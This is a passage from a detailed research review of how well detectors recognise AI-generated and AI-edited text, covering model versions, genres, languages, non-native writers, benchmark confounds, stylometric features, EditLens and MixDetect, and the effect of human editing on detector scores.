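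A detector trained on the model version it had to recognise typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught at least 85% for 18 of the 20 versions tested. But they caught only 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the first open model in a new family from Meta. For Meta's previous version, Llama 4, the figure was 99.2%. The two failures coincided with the largest changes in vocabulary between consecutive versions.

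Retraining on new models doesn't fully solve the problem, because people go on using old ones. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. Nakajima and Mizuno therefore tried two ways of covering all 23 versions at once:

- Running 23 separate detectors and flagging an abstract if any of them did caught at least 98.6% of the rewrites by every version, but it also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. (If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 21%.)
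- A single detector trained on a mixture of all the versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but missed 33.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer, even though its training data included some.

The commercial detector in the study, Pangram 3.3.2, flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts and missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. This result may differ from the 97% that Desai and colleagues measured because the two tests used different versions of Pangram and because rewritten text is harder to detect than text a model composed from the start. Muse-Glimmer's rewrites also seem unusually hard to detect. In both tests, Pangram falsely flagged few human texts. On unfamiliar text, it apparently tends to miss AI writing rather than flag human writing.

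This matters when comparing flagged shares over time. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* also found text from newer models harder to recognise, though the effect was much smaller. The newest group of chat models was right about 95% of the time on text from two older generations and 91.5% of the time on text from their own generation.

### Unfamiliar genres, short passages and other languages

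Tests on mathematical writing show how much a detector depends on the kind of text in its training data. Pangram 4's developers left mathematical prompts out of their evaluation. Huang and colleagues took proofs and ordinary paragraphs from papers from 2019 to 2021, removed one passage at a time, and asked a model to write the missing passage in the style of the rest. The table shows the share of passages by five leading models that each detector caught when given text extracted from a PDF. All thresholds allow a false positive rate of 0.1%, except in the row that uses Pangram's own labels.

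| Detector | Ordinary paragraphs | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Pangram 4, own labels | 69.4% | 32.4% |
| Pangram 4, new threshold | 87.1% | 65.6% |
| Classifier trained on such passages | 92.0% | 87.7% |
| SnapJudge, which reads an image of the page | 92.8% | 91.8% |

A classifier trained on similar passages caught most of the AI ones, so the human and AI versions of a proof evidently differ enough to tell apart. Pangram's low score was therefore a failure of this detector, not a limit of the kind Sadasivan and colleagues describe. The failure was partly due to Pangram's cautious threshold, since a new threshold doubled the share of proofs it caught. The share caught at the new threshold is a rough figure, because the researchers could afford to score only 3,000 human passages with Pangram, and 0.1% of 3,000 is three passages.

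Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT detected almost none of the AI text. Nakajima and Mizuno found nearly as poor a result on ordinary scientific abstracts, where both methods missed more than two-thirds of each model's rewrites. In both tests the AI text followed a human original or the style of the surrounding paper, which may have made it less predictable than an answer to a simple prompt. Another possible explanation is that the small models that do the scoring are several years old. Neither study shows which explanation matters more, but the high scores these methods earned on ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 don't carry over to such text.

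Short passages are difficult for all methods, but more so for some than others. Janga and Zhan showed that Binoculars performs poorly on them. Huang and colleagues found that Pangram 4 was especially weak on short passages, while their own detectors stayed accurate below 100 words. Many headline figures exclude such texts. The AI documents in Emi and Spero's benchmark all have at least 50 words, so the 99% accuracy reported on it has little bearing on a one-line comment or a short product review.

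In languages other than English, a detector can produce few false positives and still miss much of the AI text. Hans and colleagues found this when they tested Binoculars on Russian, Arabic, Urdu and Bulgarian. They attribute the misses to the Falcon models that do the scoring, which write poorly in these languages. Emi and Spero report accuracies between 98.1% and 99.95% for Pangram in seven languages, on product reviews, Wikipedia articles and BBC news. There is less independent evidence. Atkinson and O'Bryan, whose work Pangram partly funded, ran it on 495 Chinese government documents from 2021 and got scores near zero. This is good evidence of few false positives in Chinese, but a test on documents from 2021 can't measure how much AI text the detector would catch. The open version of Pangram missed most of the non-English AI texts in Visokay and colleagues' tests.

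In a large Russian collection that Kirichenko describes, detectors recognised freely generated text with an accuracy of 0.99 but machine-translated text with an accuracy of only 0.62. A translation takes its content and much of its structure from the original, so it contains less of the model's own writing for a detector to find. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram 4.1's documentation excludes AI translations and reference lists from the detector's scope and warns of errors from PDF extraction. A collection of academic papers is likely to contain all three.

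### Essays by non-native English writers

The best-known evidence that detectors can be unfair comes from a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran commercial detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. According to Hans and colleagues, the detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of the essays. This was probably because the detectors relied on how predictable the text was, and people with smaller vocabularies tend to choose common words, as language models do.

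Later tests of particular detectors gave much better results. GPTZero flagged seven of the same 91 essays (7.7%) after its developers updated it in October 2023. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none, although its training data had excluded them. Ninety-one essays are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 3%, but Pangram also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school students learning English and 0.09% of 5,600 by undergraduates in Asia. Its training data contained 165,000 other texts by non-native writers, which probably helped. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for English learners, and correcting the essays' grammar did not change that figure.

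However, Kirichenko cites a 2026 comparison of sixteen systems in which learners' essays were still labeled machine-written more often than other essays. The very uneven error rates in *Style as a Confound* also came from non-native academic writing. Even Pangram had room to improve, since *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) describes version 3.3, from May 2026, as having fewer false positives on non-native English than before. The claim that AI detectors generally flag most non-native writing is out of date, but a school that buys a detector still needs to know how that version performs on essays like its students'.

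### How a test collection can mislead

Researchers usually take human texts from existing publications and generate the AI texts themselves. The two groups then differ in many ways besides authorship, and a detector can score well by picking up on those differences. In Kirichenko's Russian collection of 1,079 machine texts and 803 human ones, a classifier that received only the name of each document's source, and none of its words, had a median AUC of 1.0. A classifier with 22 measures of style reached 0.997. The source name was enough because every source supplied only one kind of text, so the first score doesn't measure the ability to recognize authorship. When the source-based classifier was given human documents from a new source, it typically flagged all of them.

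This means that the style measures' high score can't show how well they would work on a website or in a classroom where human and AI texts come from the same place, though they may still be useful. Pangram's mirrors reduce the problem by matching topic and length. Emi and Spero also standardise quotation marks and spacing and remove emojis from their benchmark. Other differences are harder to remove. When Huang and colleagues used software to read text from page images of mathematical papers, they found that it can give human writing symbols that AI models often use.

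Dates could also give away which texts are AI-written, since the human texts in most benchmarks are older. Desai and colleagues tested this by changing every year in 190 documents to 2026. For the three leading chat models they tried, no more than four of the 190 verdicts changed, about as many as when they reran the same prompt. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker open model, 29 verdicts about who supplied the ideas changed from human to AI.

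The disagreement among Kirichenko's four procedures, introduced in the first section, also depended on formatting. The procedures were an index of style features with fixed weights, a trained classifier, a measure of predictability, and a chat model acting as judge. Kirichenko compared texts that models wrote from a neutral brief with texts for the same tasks from a brief that told the model to avoid typical features of machine writing. With the second brief, the index fell by 1.8 points out of 100, the classifier's probability of machine origin fell by 0.09, and the texts became less predictable, which also counts as less machine-like. But the judge's score rose by 0.5 points out of 100. These changes are all small but unlikely to be due to chance. When Kirichenko left out formatting features, the index rose by 2.0 points instead of falling, and the classifier no longer showed a clear change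 in either direction.

Formatting can change a classifier's verdict even when the words stay the same. Kirichenko removed the markers for bold type from a machine-written document, which made the software that prepared the text treat the bold lines as ordinary prose instead of headings. All six versions of the classifier that could score the document changed their verdict from machine to human, and the probability of machine origin fell from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23. Such reversals were rare. Across 60 documents, changing the markup altered an average of 2.3% of the classifier's decisions. Still, two research teams could run the same classifier on the same words and reach opposite verdicts because they had cleaned the files differently.

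## Stylistic traces of AI writing and of AI editing

Trained classifiers learn their own patterns from text, and it is hard to tell which ones they use. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style through countable features such as vocabulary range and sentence length, is often less accurate but much easier to inspect. It can also be used to compare the traces a model leaves when it edits a person's text with those it leaves when it writes from scratch, and the evidence so far suggests that they differ. Simple measures of style separate most AI-generated text from human writing but do much worse on AI-edited text, though classifiers trained on edited examples can often recognise it.

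### Four features of style

Lexical diversity is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Lexical density is the share of words that carry content, as opposed to function words such as "the", "and" and "over". Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its words. If *p*(*w*) is the share of the text that the word *w* takes up, then

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\,\log_2 p(w).$$

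Burstiness is the standard deviation of the counts of the different words, divided by their mean. It is high when a few words occur very often and most occur once. (GPTZero's measure of the same name, described in the previous section, is a different one.)

The table gives all four for two sentences of eleven words, ignoring punctuation.

| Feature | "The cat saw the dog, and the dog saw the cat." | "A grey heron watched two otters fight over one small trout." |
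|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Lexical density | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Entropy | 2.19 | 3.46 |
| Burstiness | 0.45 | 0 |

The eleven-word sentence about the cat has only five different words, and "the" appears four times. The sentence about the heron repeats no words, so its diversity and entropy are as high as possible for its length.

These measures depend on text length. A longer text repeats more of its words, which lowers lexical diversity, but it also uses more distinct words, which tends to raise entropy. If the AI texts in a collection are shorter than the human ones, a difference in diversity may be due only to length.

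### What AI-generated texts have in common

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured these four features and ten others, including sentence length, punctuation, the share of long words and two readability formulas. They had eight open models write about 40,000 texts and compared these with about 5,000 human texts in the same five genres: Wikipedia articles, how-to guides, scientific abstracts, answers on Reddit, and stories. A simple classifier using a weighted sum of the features correctly identified 91.7% of the texts in a balanced test.

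To find out which features mattered, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time, retrained the classifier and measured how far its accuracy fell. They did this for all the texts together, then for each genre and each model. Lexical diversity was among the five most important features in 13 of the 14 comparisons, and entropy in 12. The AI texts averaged two standard deviations above the human texts in lexical diversity and one above in entropy, so the models repeated words less than people did. This is compatible with the low perplexity of AI text, because a word that hasn't occurred before can still be easy to predict from its context.

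Text length doesn't explain the result. Shan and colleagues divided the texts into four groups by length. In every group, the classifier's accuracy was between 90% and 95%, and lexical diversity was the most important feature.

Accuracy varied more between models than between genres. With a separate classifier for each model, accuracy was 99.1% for the smaller of two Qwen models and 92.5% for the larger, and 98.8% for GPT-OSS 20B and 79.5% for GPT-OSS 120B. Guessing would be right half the time, so 79.5% is weak for a classifier built to detect a single model. For GPT-OSS 120B, burstiness mattered most to the classifier's accuracy, and lexical diversity contributed nothing.

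Two proprietary models were about as hard to recognise, with an accuracy of 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. Entropy was not among the five most important features for either. The low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that newer models write more like people. In a smaller experiment from the same study, on how randomly a model picks its words, the classifier reached only 80.7% on texts by Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 97.8% in the main test. The researchers warn that the two figures aren't directly comparable because the experiment used only 1,000 prompts. However, a classifier with 14 inputs shouldn't need many more texts than that, so something else in the set-up may have lowered the accuracy. It may have had the same effect on the results for the proprietary models, which the researchers also tested on a smaller sample. The low figure for GPT-OSS 120B comes from the main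 test and doesn't have this problem.

The prompts also affect how to interpret the comparison. Some Reddit prompts specified a particular voice, such as a ten-year-old's. For scientific abstracts, the example prompt includes the original abstract and an instruction to rephrase it, so those texts are AI-edited rather than AI-generated. The classifier was 92.6% accurate on abstracts, which suggests that a complete rephrasing can leave much the same trace as writing from scratch.

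### What changes when a model edits

In the second half of the study, three of the models edited 200 human texts from each genre. They followed 31 instructions, such as "Paraphrase this" and "Make this longer with more evidence", each with a request to change about 30%, 50% or 70% of the text. Shan and colleagues set some texts aside for training and compared the remaining 273,420 edited versions with the originals.

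They express each change as an effect size, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Lexical diversity rose slightly (+0.24) and entropy fell slightly (−0.28), whereas both are higher in AI-generated text. By far the largest effect they report is a drop in lexical density (−3.10), which would mean that editing replaces many content words with function words.

That last figure conflicts with the study's own breakdown. Lexical density rose for seven of the eight types of edit, with effects between +0.17 and +0.45, and barely changed for grammar correction (−0.01). It also rose in four of the five genres. The average change over all edits is a weighted average of the changes for each type, so it can't be strongly negative if almost all of them are positive. Until someone resolves the conflict, it's safer not to treat a fall in lexical density as a sign of AI editing.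 If the cause is an error in computing the feature, it may also have affected the classifiers that used it.

Entropy fell when the instruction was to be concise (−0.61) and rose when it was to add detail (+0.47), so a fall in entropy isn't a general sign of editing either. Because the word count also fell in the first case and rose in the second, the change in entropy probably reflects length more than style.

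For a more useful comparison, the table shows the AUC of the 14 features and of EditLens, a classifier trained on AI-edited text.

| Comparison | 14 style features | EditLens |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI-generated | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| AI-edited and AI-generated | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Human and AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Despite an AUC of 0.80, the style features caught only 17.5% of the edited texts at a false positive rate of 1%, while EditLens caught 76%. A style classifier trained to choose among all three classes misclassified 32% of the edited texts as human writing and 5.5% as AI-generated. Editing usually preserves the subject and much of the structure of the original, which helps explain why general statistics of vocabulary and sentence length stay close to the author's own.

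The frequencies of particular words change more. "Notably" was 27 times as frequent in the edited texts as in human ones, "consequently" 21 times and "additionally" six times. Language models use such marker words more often than people do. The choice of these words doesn't directly affect a feature like lexical diversity, which ignores which particular words appear, but EditLens can use them because it takes the text itself as input. "It is important to", a phrase reputed to be typical of AI, was less than a fifth as frequent in the edited texts as in human writing.

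### How EditLens estimates the amount of editing

Thai and colleagues built EditLens on the view that AI editing is a matter of degree. A detector with two labels has to put a corrected comma and a complete rewrite on one side or the other, and a third label for mixed text still treats all mixed texts alike. EditLens instead gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Its developers trained it in four steps:

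1. They collected human texts from before the spread of language models, including reviews, news, stories and educational web pages. Three models edited these texts according to prompts from a list of 303, and also wrote entirely new texts to match the human ones.
2. They measured how far each edited version had moved from its original. One measure uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and takes the cosine distance between the two lists.
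3. They converted the distance *d* into a target. Distances up to 0.03 count as human and become 0, distances of 0.15 or more count as fully AI and become 1, and those in between become (*d* − 0.03) / 0.12. An edit with a distance of 0.09 therefore has a target of 0.5.
4. They trained an open language model to predict the amount of editing from the edited version alone. The best variant sorts a text into four bands and averages the bands' values, weighted by the probability it gives to each.

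EditLens needs the original text only during training. After that, it uses only the wording of the finished text to estimate how much an AI model changed the original.

The developers also measured the share of phrases in the edited version that closely resemble a phrase in the original. To check that the measures matched human judgment, they asked three people with long experience of AI writing to compare two edits of the same text and choose the one with more AI editing. Over 100 such comparisons, agreement among the three people and the cosine distance was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is reasonable agreement, but it means that people who know AI writing well often disagree about which of two texts a model has edited more.

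The next table shows how well each detector labeled texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated. For detectors that output a single score, the researchers chose two thresholds on separate data.

| Detector | Accuracy | F1, human | F1, AI-edited | F1, AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 90.2% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| GPTZero | 74.7% | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Pangram | 73.0% | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
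| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.6% | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Binoculars | 48.5% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

Almost all of EditLens's advantage over the commercial detectors comes from human and edited texts. Its accuracy at separating fully AI-generated texts from all others was 96.4%, compared with 92.3% for Pangram. The comparison favours EditLens, because its developers trained it on the same kind of text and used its own scale to define the classes. Its average F1 over the three classes fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on emails, a genre outside its training data, and to 0.85 on text from a model outside its training data.

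Three of the four EditLens authors work for the company that sells Pangram, so independent tests matter. They released the data and the models, which made such tests possible, and Pew Research Center has used EditLens to study web pages. Shan and colleagues' AUC of 0.97 on human and edited text is a partly independent confirmation, because they took their editing instructions from EditLens's test data but used different models to carry them out. A smaller public version of EditLens did worse on unfamiliar material. In *MIXDETECT*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured its average F1 as 0.88 on the original test set and 0.67 on the emails.

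### AI-polished text

It is easier to check whether a score tracks the amount of editing when that amount varies systematically. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, built a dataset for this purpose, APT-Eval. They took 300 human texts in six genres, including blogs, emails, news and speeches, and asked five models to polish them. Four instructions ranged from "extremely minor" to "major" polishing, and seven others asked the model to change a fixed share of the words, from 1% to 75%. They discarded versions whose meaning differed too much from the original, which left 14,704 polished texts.

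They tested twelve detectors at thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% to 8% of unpolished human texts. Light polishing sharply increased the share flagged. GLTR, an early likelihood method, flagged 7% of the human originals and 41% of the versions with extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o. Pangram flagged 43% of the versions most lightly polished by Llama 2 7B, and GPTZero flagged 65%.

Saha and Feizi call these flags false positives, since people wrote almost every word. The flags would be correct under a rule that forbids any use of AI, and the numbers alone are not enough to decide which rule is right. Many detectors also had a more basic failure: they barely responded to the amount of polishing. One classifier flagged 48% of the texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of texts when the polishing model was asked to change 1% of the words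 and 9.6% when it was asked to change 75%. The choice of polishing model made a larger difference. On average, detectors flagged 46% of texts polished by Llama 2 7B and 23% of those polished by DeepSeek-V3. Two students who followed the same policy could therefore get different results if one used an older model.

EditLens did better on the same texts. Thai and colleagues compared each detector's scores with the Levenshtein distance between the original and polished versions, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The correlation was 0.80 for EditLens, 0.62 for Pangram and 0.33 for Binoculars. Pangram's scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1, as expected of a binary classifier, while EditLens's scores rose gradually with the amount of polishing. These results are for 2025 versions of Pangram, and later versions may respond differently.

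### How much of a text, and how heavily

A single score can't distinguish a text in which a model lightly changed almost every sentence from one in which it rewrote a single paragraph. MixDetect, the system that Bao and colleagues developed, separates the two. They define the scope *Q* as the share of words that the editing affected, the intensity *M* as the average size of the change to those words, and the overall amount of editing as their product:

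$$S = Q \times M.$$

*S* is 0.2 both when a model changes 80% of the words with an intensity of 0.25 and when it changes 25% of the words with an intensity of 0.8.

To create training labels, a program aligns each edited text with its original. It first matches identical passages, then pairs the remaining words by their similarity in context, keeping them in order. An unchanged word gets a score of 0, and an inserted word gets 1. A replacement gets a higher score the less it resembles the word it replaced. A model then learns to predict, for each word of the finished text, whether an AI edited it and how strongly. Deleted words get no label because they don't appear in the finished text.

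MixDetect identified edited words with an AUC of 0.885. Its predictions of the intensity of individual changes were much less reliable, with a correlation of only 0.38 with the reference values. The correlation was 0.64 for the average intensity of a whole text and 0.88 for scope. Predicting intensity and scope separately also made the model less accurate at locating edited words. A variant that predicted only their product had an AUC of 0.945.

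On APT-Eval, when models were asked for heavier polishing, they mainly increased the scope of their edits (how many words they changed), while the intensity (how much they changed each word) stayed fairly stable. On texts that the writing assistant Grammarly had edited, the instruction "Make it more detailed" produced one of the largest increases in scope, and "Paraphrase it" produced a relatively large increase in intensity.

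Bao and colleagues also ran a control to check whether MixDetect was simply responding to signs of revision, since revised text tends to be more polished whoever revised it. They compared 86 texts that people had revised themselves with AI-edited versions of the same texts. The average score was 0.011 both before and after the human revision, and 0.594 for the AI-edited versions. In all 86 cases, the AI-edited version scored higher than both human drafts. This is good evidence that MixDetect responds to the way models edit, at least for texts of this kind.

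### Nine stages of editing

Real documents often go through several rounds of editing. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark*, created OpAI-Bench to study how detection changes as edits accumulate. They began with 15,722 human documents (student essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts) and had models edit each in eight steps. The share of edited sentences rose from 0% in the original to 50% in version 4 and 100% in version 8. Each step also had its own operation, such as polishing, paraphrasing, restyling, compressing or expanding the text.

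On whole documents, some older detectors respond little to such editing. The table gives the share of documents that two of them flagged.

| Detector and genre | Human original | 15% edited | 50% edited | 100% edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR, essays | 28.8% | 33.7% | 42.8% | 55.8% |
| RADAR, government reports | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, essays | 16.3% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
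| Fast-DetectGPT, news | 47.7% | 48.5% | 22.2% | 23.9% |

RADAR, a trained classifier, worked to some extent on essays and not at all on reports. In news, Fast-DetectGPT flagged nearly as many human originals as articles with 15% of their sentences edited. The researchers credit it with detecting these early edits because its F1 was 0.65, but that score reflects a threshold that flags about half of everything. It flagged fully edited news articles only half as often as human ones, which is worse than guessing. The researchers asked the model for a natural, "human-written" style in three of the five editing operations, which may have made the edited sentences harder to detect.

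Only some of Bsharat and colleagues' results support their conclusion that mixed versions are often harder to detect than the human original or the fully edited version. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to label each sentence of an essay, its accuracy was 91% on the human originals, 63% on the half-edited version, 75% on version 6 and 64% on the fully edited version. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were least accurate on the fully edited version in all four genres. Gemini 3 Flash labelled only 43% of the sentences correctly in fully edited essays and 23% in fully edited reports.

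The drop at version 4 is common, but the half-and-half mixture is probably not the main cause. The model also compressed sentences in that version, and in separate tests with the share of edited sentences held constant, compression was generally harder to detect than paraphrase or expansion. This may be because a shortened sentence contains few words that the model added. When the researchers edited each version directly from the original instead of building on earlier edits, the drop became smaller but didn't disappear.

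The labels in OpAI-Bench also make some of these errors hard to interpret. They count every word of a rewritten sentence as AI, even when the model was told to polish lightly and kept most of the wording. *HACo-Det* (2025) argues for the opposite rule, that words kept in a paraphrase still belong to the original author. MixDetect's labels also give unchanged words a score of 0. Thai and colleagues think that no word of a paraphrased text can be correctly assigned to one author. The same prediction about a word can therefore be right under one rule and wrong under another.

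### Whether AI text is one detectable thing

Shan and colleagues conclude that AI generation and AI editing leave qualitatively different traces, and their results support this for the 14 features they measured. A classifier that relies on high lexical diversity and entropy will miss most edited text. The classifier they used for generated text labelled fewer than a third of the edited versions as AI, even when 60% to 80% of the words had changed.

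MixDetect provides evidence that AI writing and AI editing also leave some of the same traces. Bao and colleagues trained one version only on human and AI-edited texts, with no fully AI-generated examples. It still scored generated texts higher than edited ones, and these scores separated generated texts from all others with an average F1 of 0.91. The shared traces are probably in the choice of words and phrases, which general measures of vocabulary mostly miss.

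A text can also carry separate traces of whoever composed it and whoever edited it. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Actor*, built a detector for four classes: human text, human text that a model polished, AI-generated text, and AI-generated text that someone disguised as human. It represents the composer's contribution by how the parts of an argument relate, for instance as cause or contrast, and the editor's contribution by the style of short segments. *Beyond the Final Actor* reports that, at a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 84% of the polished texts and 74% to 75% of the texts in the other two AI classes. This suggests that the structure of an argument can remain useful for detection after the wording changes.

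The studies describe overlapping traces whose strength depends on the model, the genre and the kind of edit. A sensitivity figure is therefore meaningful only for a stated kind of AI influence.

### What a score on a scale of editing can mean

EditLens was trained to predict the distance between two versions of a text, rescaled so that a cosine distance of 0.15 already counts as 1. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that AI wrote half the text, and it doesn't show who had the ideas. In tests by Shan and colleagues, EditLens scored 20% of paraphrased human texts and 38% of human texts edited for clarity above its cut-off for AI-generated text. Someone who worked out an argument and asked a model to express it more clearly could receive the same score as someone who asked a model for the whole essay.

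The score also does not count edits. Thai and colleagues found that the average score of human texts rose by 0.38 after a model edited them once. When the model edited texts that were already AI-generated, the score fell by 0.05, since they were already near the top of the scale. The scale may also miss some changes. The measure based on similar phrases treats a text as unchanged if the model only deleted parts of it, although a deletion can alter what an argument implies.

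The score is also an average over possible histories. Thai and colleagues note that the best possible prediction, given only the finished text *y*, is the expected amount of change among texts that read like it:

$$f(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{amount of change} \mid \text{finished text} = y\big].$$

Suppose half of the training texts with a certain kind of wording are untouched human writing, with a target of 0, and the other half are complete AI rewrites, with a target of 1. The best score for such a text is 0.5, even though none of the texts is half-edited. If only 10% of similar texts at a school are rewrites, the correct average there is 0.1, but the detector will still give 0.5 because it learned from a different mixture.

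For a collection, this property is partly an advantage. If the mixture of human, edited and generated texts matches the training data, errors on individual texts cancel out and the average score gives the average amount of editing. When the mixture differs, as it will for almost any real collection, the average can be biased in either direction. Even a correct average of 0.3 could mean that 30% of the texts are fully AI-generated and the rest human, or that a model moderately edited every text. The distribution of scores can help distinguish these cases, but only to the extent that middle scores reflect moderate editing rather than the detector's uncertainty.

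## What happens to detection when people edit AI drafts

In most of the tests so far, a model edited a person's writing, but people also edit drafts written by models. Their edits usually lower a detector's score, sometimes enough to change its classification of the text, but seldom remove every measurable sign of the model. The effect depends on what the editor changes and which detector is used, and the amount of editing matters less than one might expect.

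### Expert editors and older detectors

*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of 2,187 AI texts that experienced editors revised. Ten open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, wrote the texts in response to prompts that people had already answered, so each AI text has a human counterpart. The prompts asked for a piece of writing, a summary, a rewrite, the answer to a question, or an answer drawn from a given passage.

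The 25 editors checked facts, removed invented details and improved the style and coherence, but they were not trying to fool detectors. They skipped texts that needed either no changes or too many. Artemova and colleagues recommended changing 20% to 40% of each text, but the editors changed about 70% on average. Editors explained that rewriting a whole section often worked better than correcting parts of it, although the main content usually stayed the same. Someone who says they lightly edited an AI draft may therefore have changed a large part of it.

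The researchers tested 33 detector settings, many of which used the same method with a different scoring model. The table gives the AUC for some of them. In every column, the detector had to separate AI texts from human answers to the same prompts. The last column covers texts edited by GPT-4o instead of a person.

| Detector | Unedited | Edited by experts | Edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, Qwen2-7B (reversed) | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
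| Log probability, Qwen2-7B | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Binoculars | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| MAGE | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| DetectGPT, Qwen2-7B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| AIGC MPU | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Log probability, GPT2-XL | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| OpenAI RoBERTa-base | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Artemova and colleagues' conclusion that expert editing evades detection holds for AIGC MPU and OpenAI's old classifier, which did no better than chance on the edited texts, but it is too strong for the better methods. Log probability, one of the simplest likelihood methods, separated expert-edited texts from human ones better with Qwen2-7B, a 2024 model, than it separated *unedited* AI texts from human ones with GPT2-XL, a 2019 model. For this method, using the older scoring model weakened detection more than expert editing did.

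In the first row, entropy means the scoring model's uncertainty about each next token, not the spread of vocabulary discussed in the previous section. The published AUC for this setting is 0.10 before editing and 0.18 after. These values are far below 0.5, which means the detector consistently ranks texts in the wrong order, although the researchers describe entropy as no better than guessing. All four scoring models produced this wrong order, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. Reversing the score gives AUCs of 0.90 and 0.82, the best results in the study.

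The drop in AUC also understates how much detection worsens at a low false positive rate. If scores for human and AI texts followed normal distributions of equal width, Binoculars would catch about 18% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 1% when its AUC is 0.84, and about 3% after expert editing, when its AUC is 0.61.

Editing by a model had much less effect on Binoculars. Llama 3.1 70B changed about 80% of each text, more than the human editors did, and Binoculars still had an AUC of 0.80. GPT-4o changed about 60%. A model that rewrites AI text replaces predictable wording with other predictable wording, which would explain the difference. For most other detectors, the gap between human and model editors was smaller. (Some tools rewrite AI text specifically to disguise it, and these can also lower a detector's sensitivity.)

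Detection also varied by task. The detectors did best on open-ended writing and on questions without a source passage, and some of the largest drops came in rewriting, summaries and answers drawn from a passage. Length may partly explain this, since experts cut the average AI summary from 143 tokens to 98, and shorter texts are harder to classify whoever wrote them.

These scores are now history. The models that wrote the drafts date from 2023 and early 2024, and the study included no commercial detectors.

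### A newer detector on the same texts

In 2025, Thai and colleagues ran EditLens, their detector for the extent of AI editing, on about half of the Beemo texts. They used only the open-ended writing and the questions without a source passage. They reasoned that AI summaries and rewrites already contain a person's material, and that answering from a passage leaves the model little choice of words.

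After people edited the AI texts, EditLens's score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell for 88.9% of them and by 0.33 on average. This is a good result, because EditLens was trained only on human texts, AI texts and human texts edited by a model, with no AI texts edited by people. If the unedited texts scored close to 1, as one would expect, the edited texts would still have scored about two-thirds on average.

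The drop varied widely between texts. Its standard deviation was 0.30, nearly as large as the average drop, so some scores hardly changed while others fell by more than half. More heavily edited texts tended to score lower, but the correlation was only moderate, at −0.40 with one measure of the change and −0.50 with another. Even the stronger correlation means the amount of editing accounts for only a quarter of the variation in scores.

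EditLens may cope with human editing where Binoculars fails, but comparing these results with the older ones doesn't establish that. The half of Beemo that Thai and colleagues used is the half on which the older detectors did best, and an average drop in score doesn't show how many edited texts would stay above a threshold.

### Ordinary writers and personal texts

Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, studied people who wanted a text to sound like themselves, a different aim from that of professional editors improving a stranger's text. Participants chose six tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. They wrote two of the texts alone. For the others, they listed some details, the model o4-mini turned these into a draft of about 150 words, and they edited the draft for at least two minutes.

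The analysis covers 81 of the 100 people recruited, because the researchers left out anyone who did not finish or who never edited a draft. The results therefore describe people who edit AI drafts, and the average user may change them less.

To measure style, Baumler and colleagues used LUAR, a model trained to place texts by the same author close together. Given one of a participant's unaided texts, LUAR picked that person's other text out of 81 candidates 45% of the time, while guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. LUAR is far from perfect, but it clearly detects individual style in texts of this kind.

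The study reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the distance between two averages in standard deviations:

$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s}.$$

The two averages are $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$, *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups, and *J* is a small-sample correction that makes almost no difference here. A *g* of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart. If both groups follow normal distributions of equal width, a random member of the higher group exceeds a random member of the lower one with probability $\Phi(|g|/\sqrt{2})$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table gives this probability, which is the same kind that AUC measures.

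| Comparison | *g* | Chance that a random pair differs in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the person's own writing, after editing and before | 0.55 | 65% |
| Similarity to AI text, after editing and before | −0.41 | 61% |
| Pangram score, after editing and before | −0.45 | 62% |
| Edited text's similarity to the person's own writing and to AI text | −1.43 | 84% |

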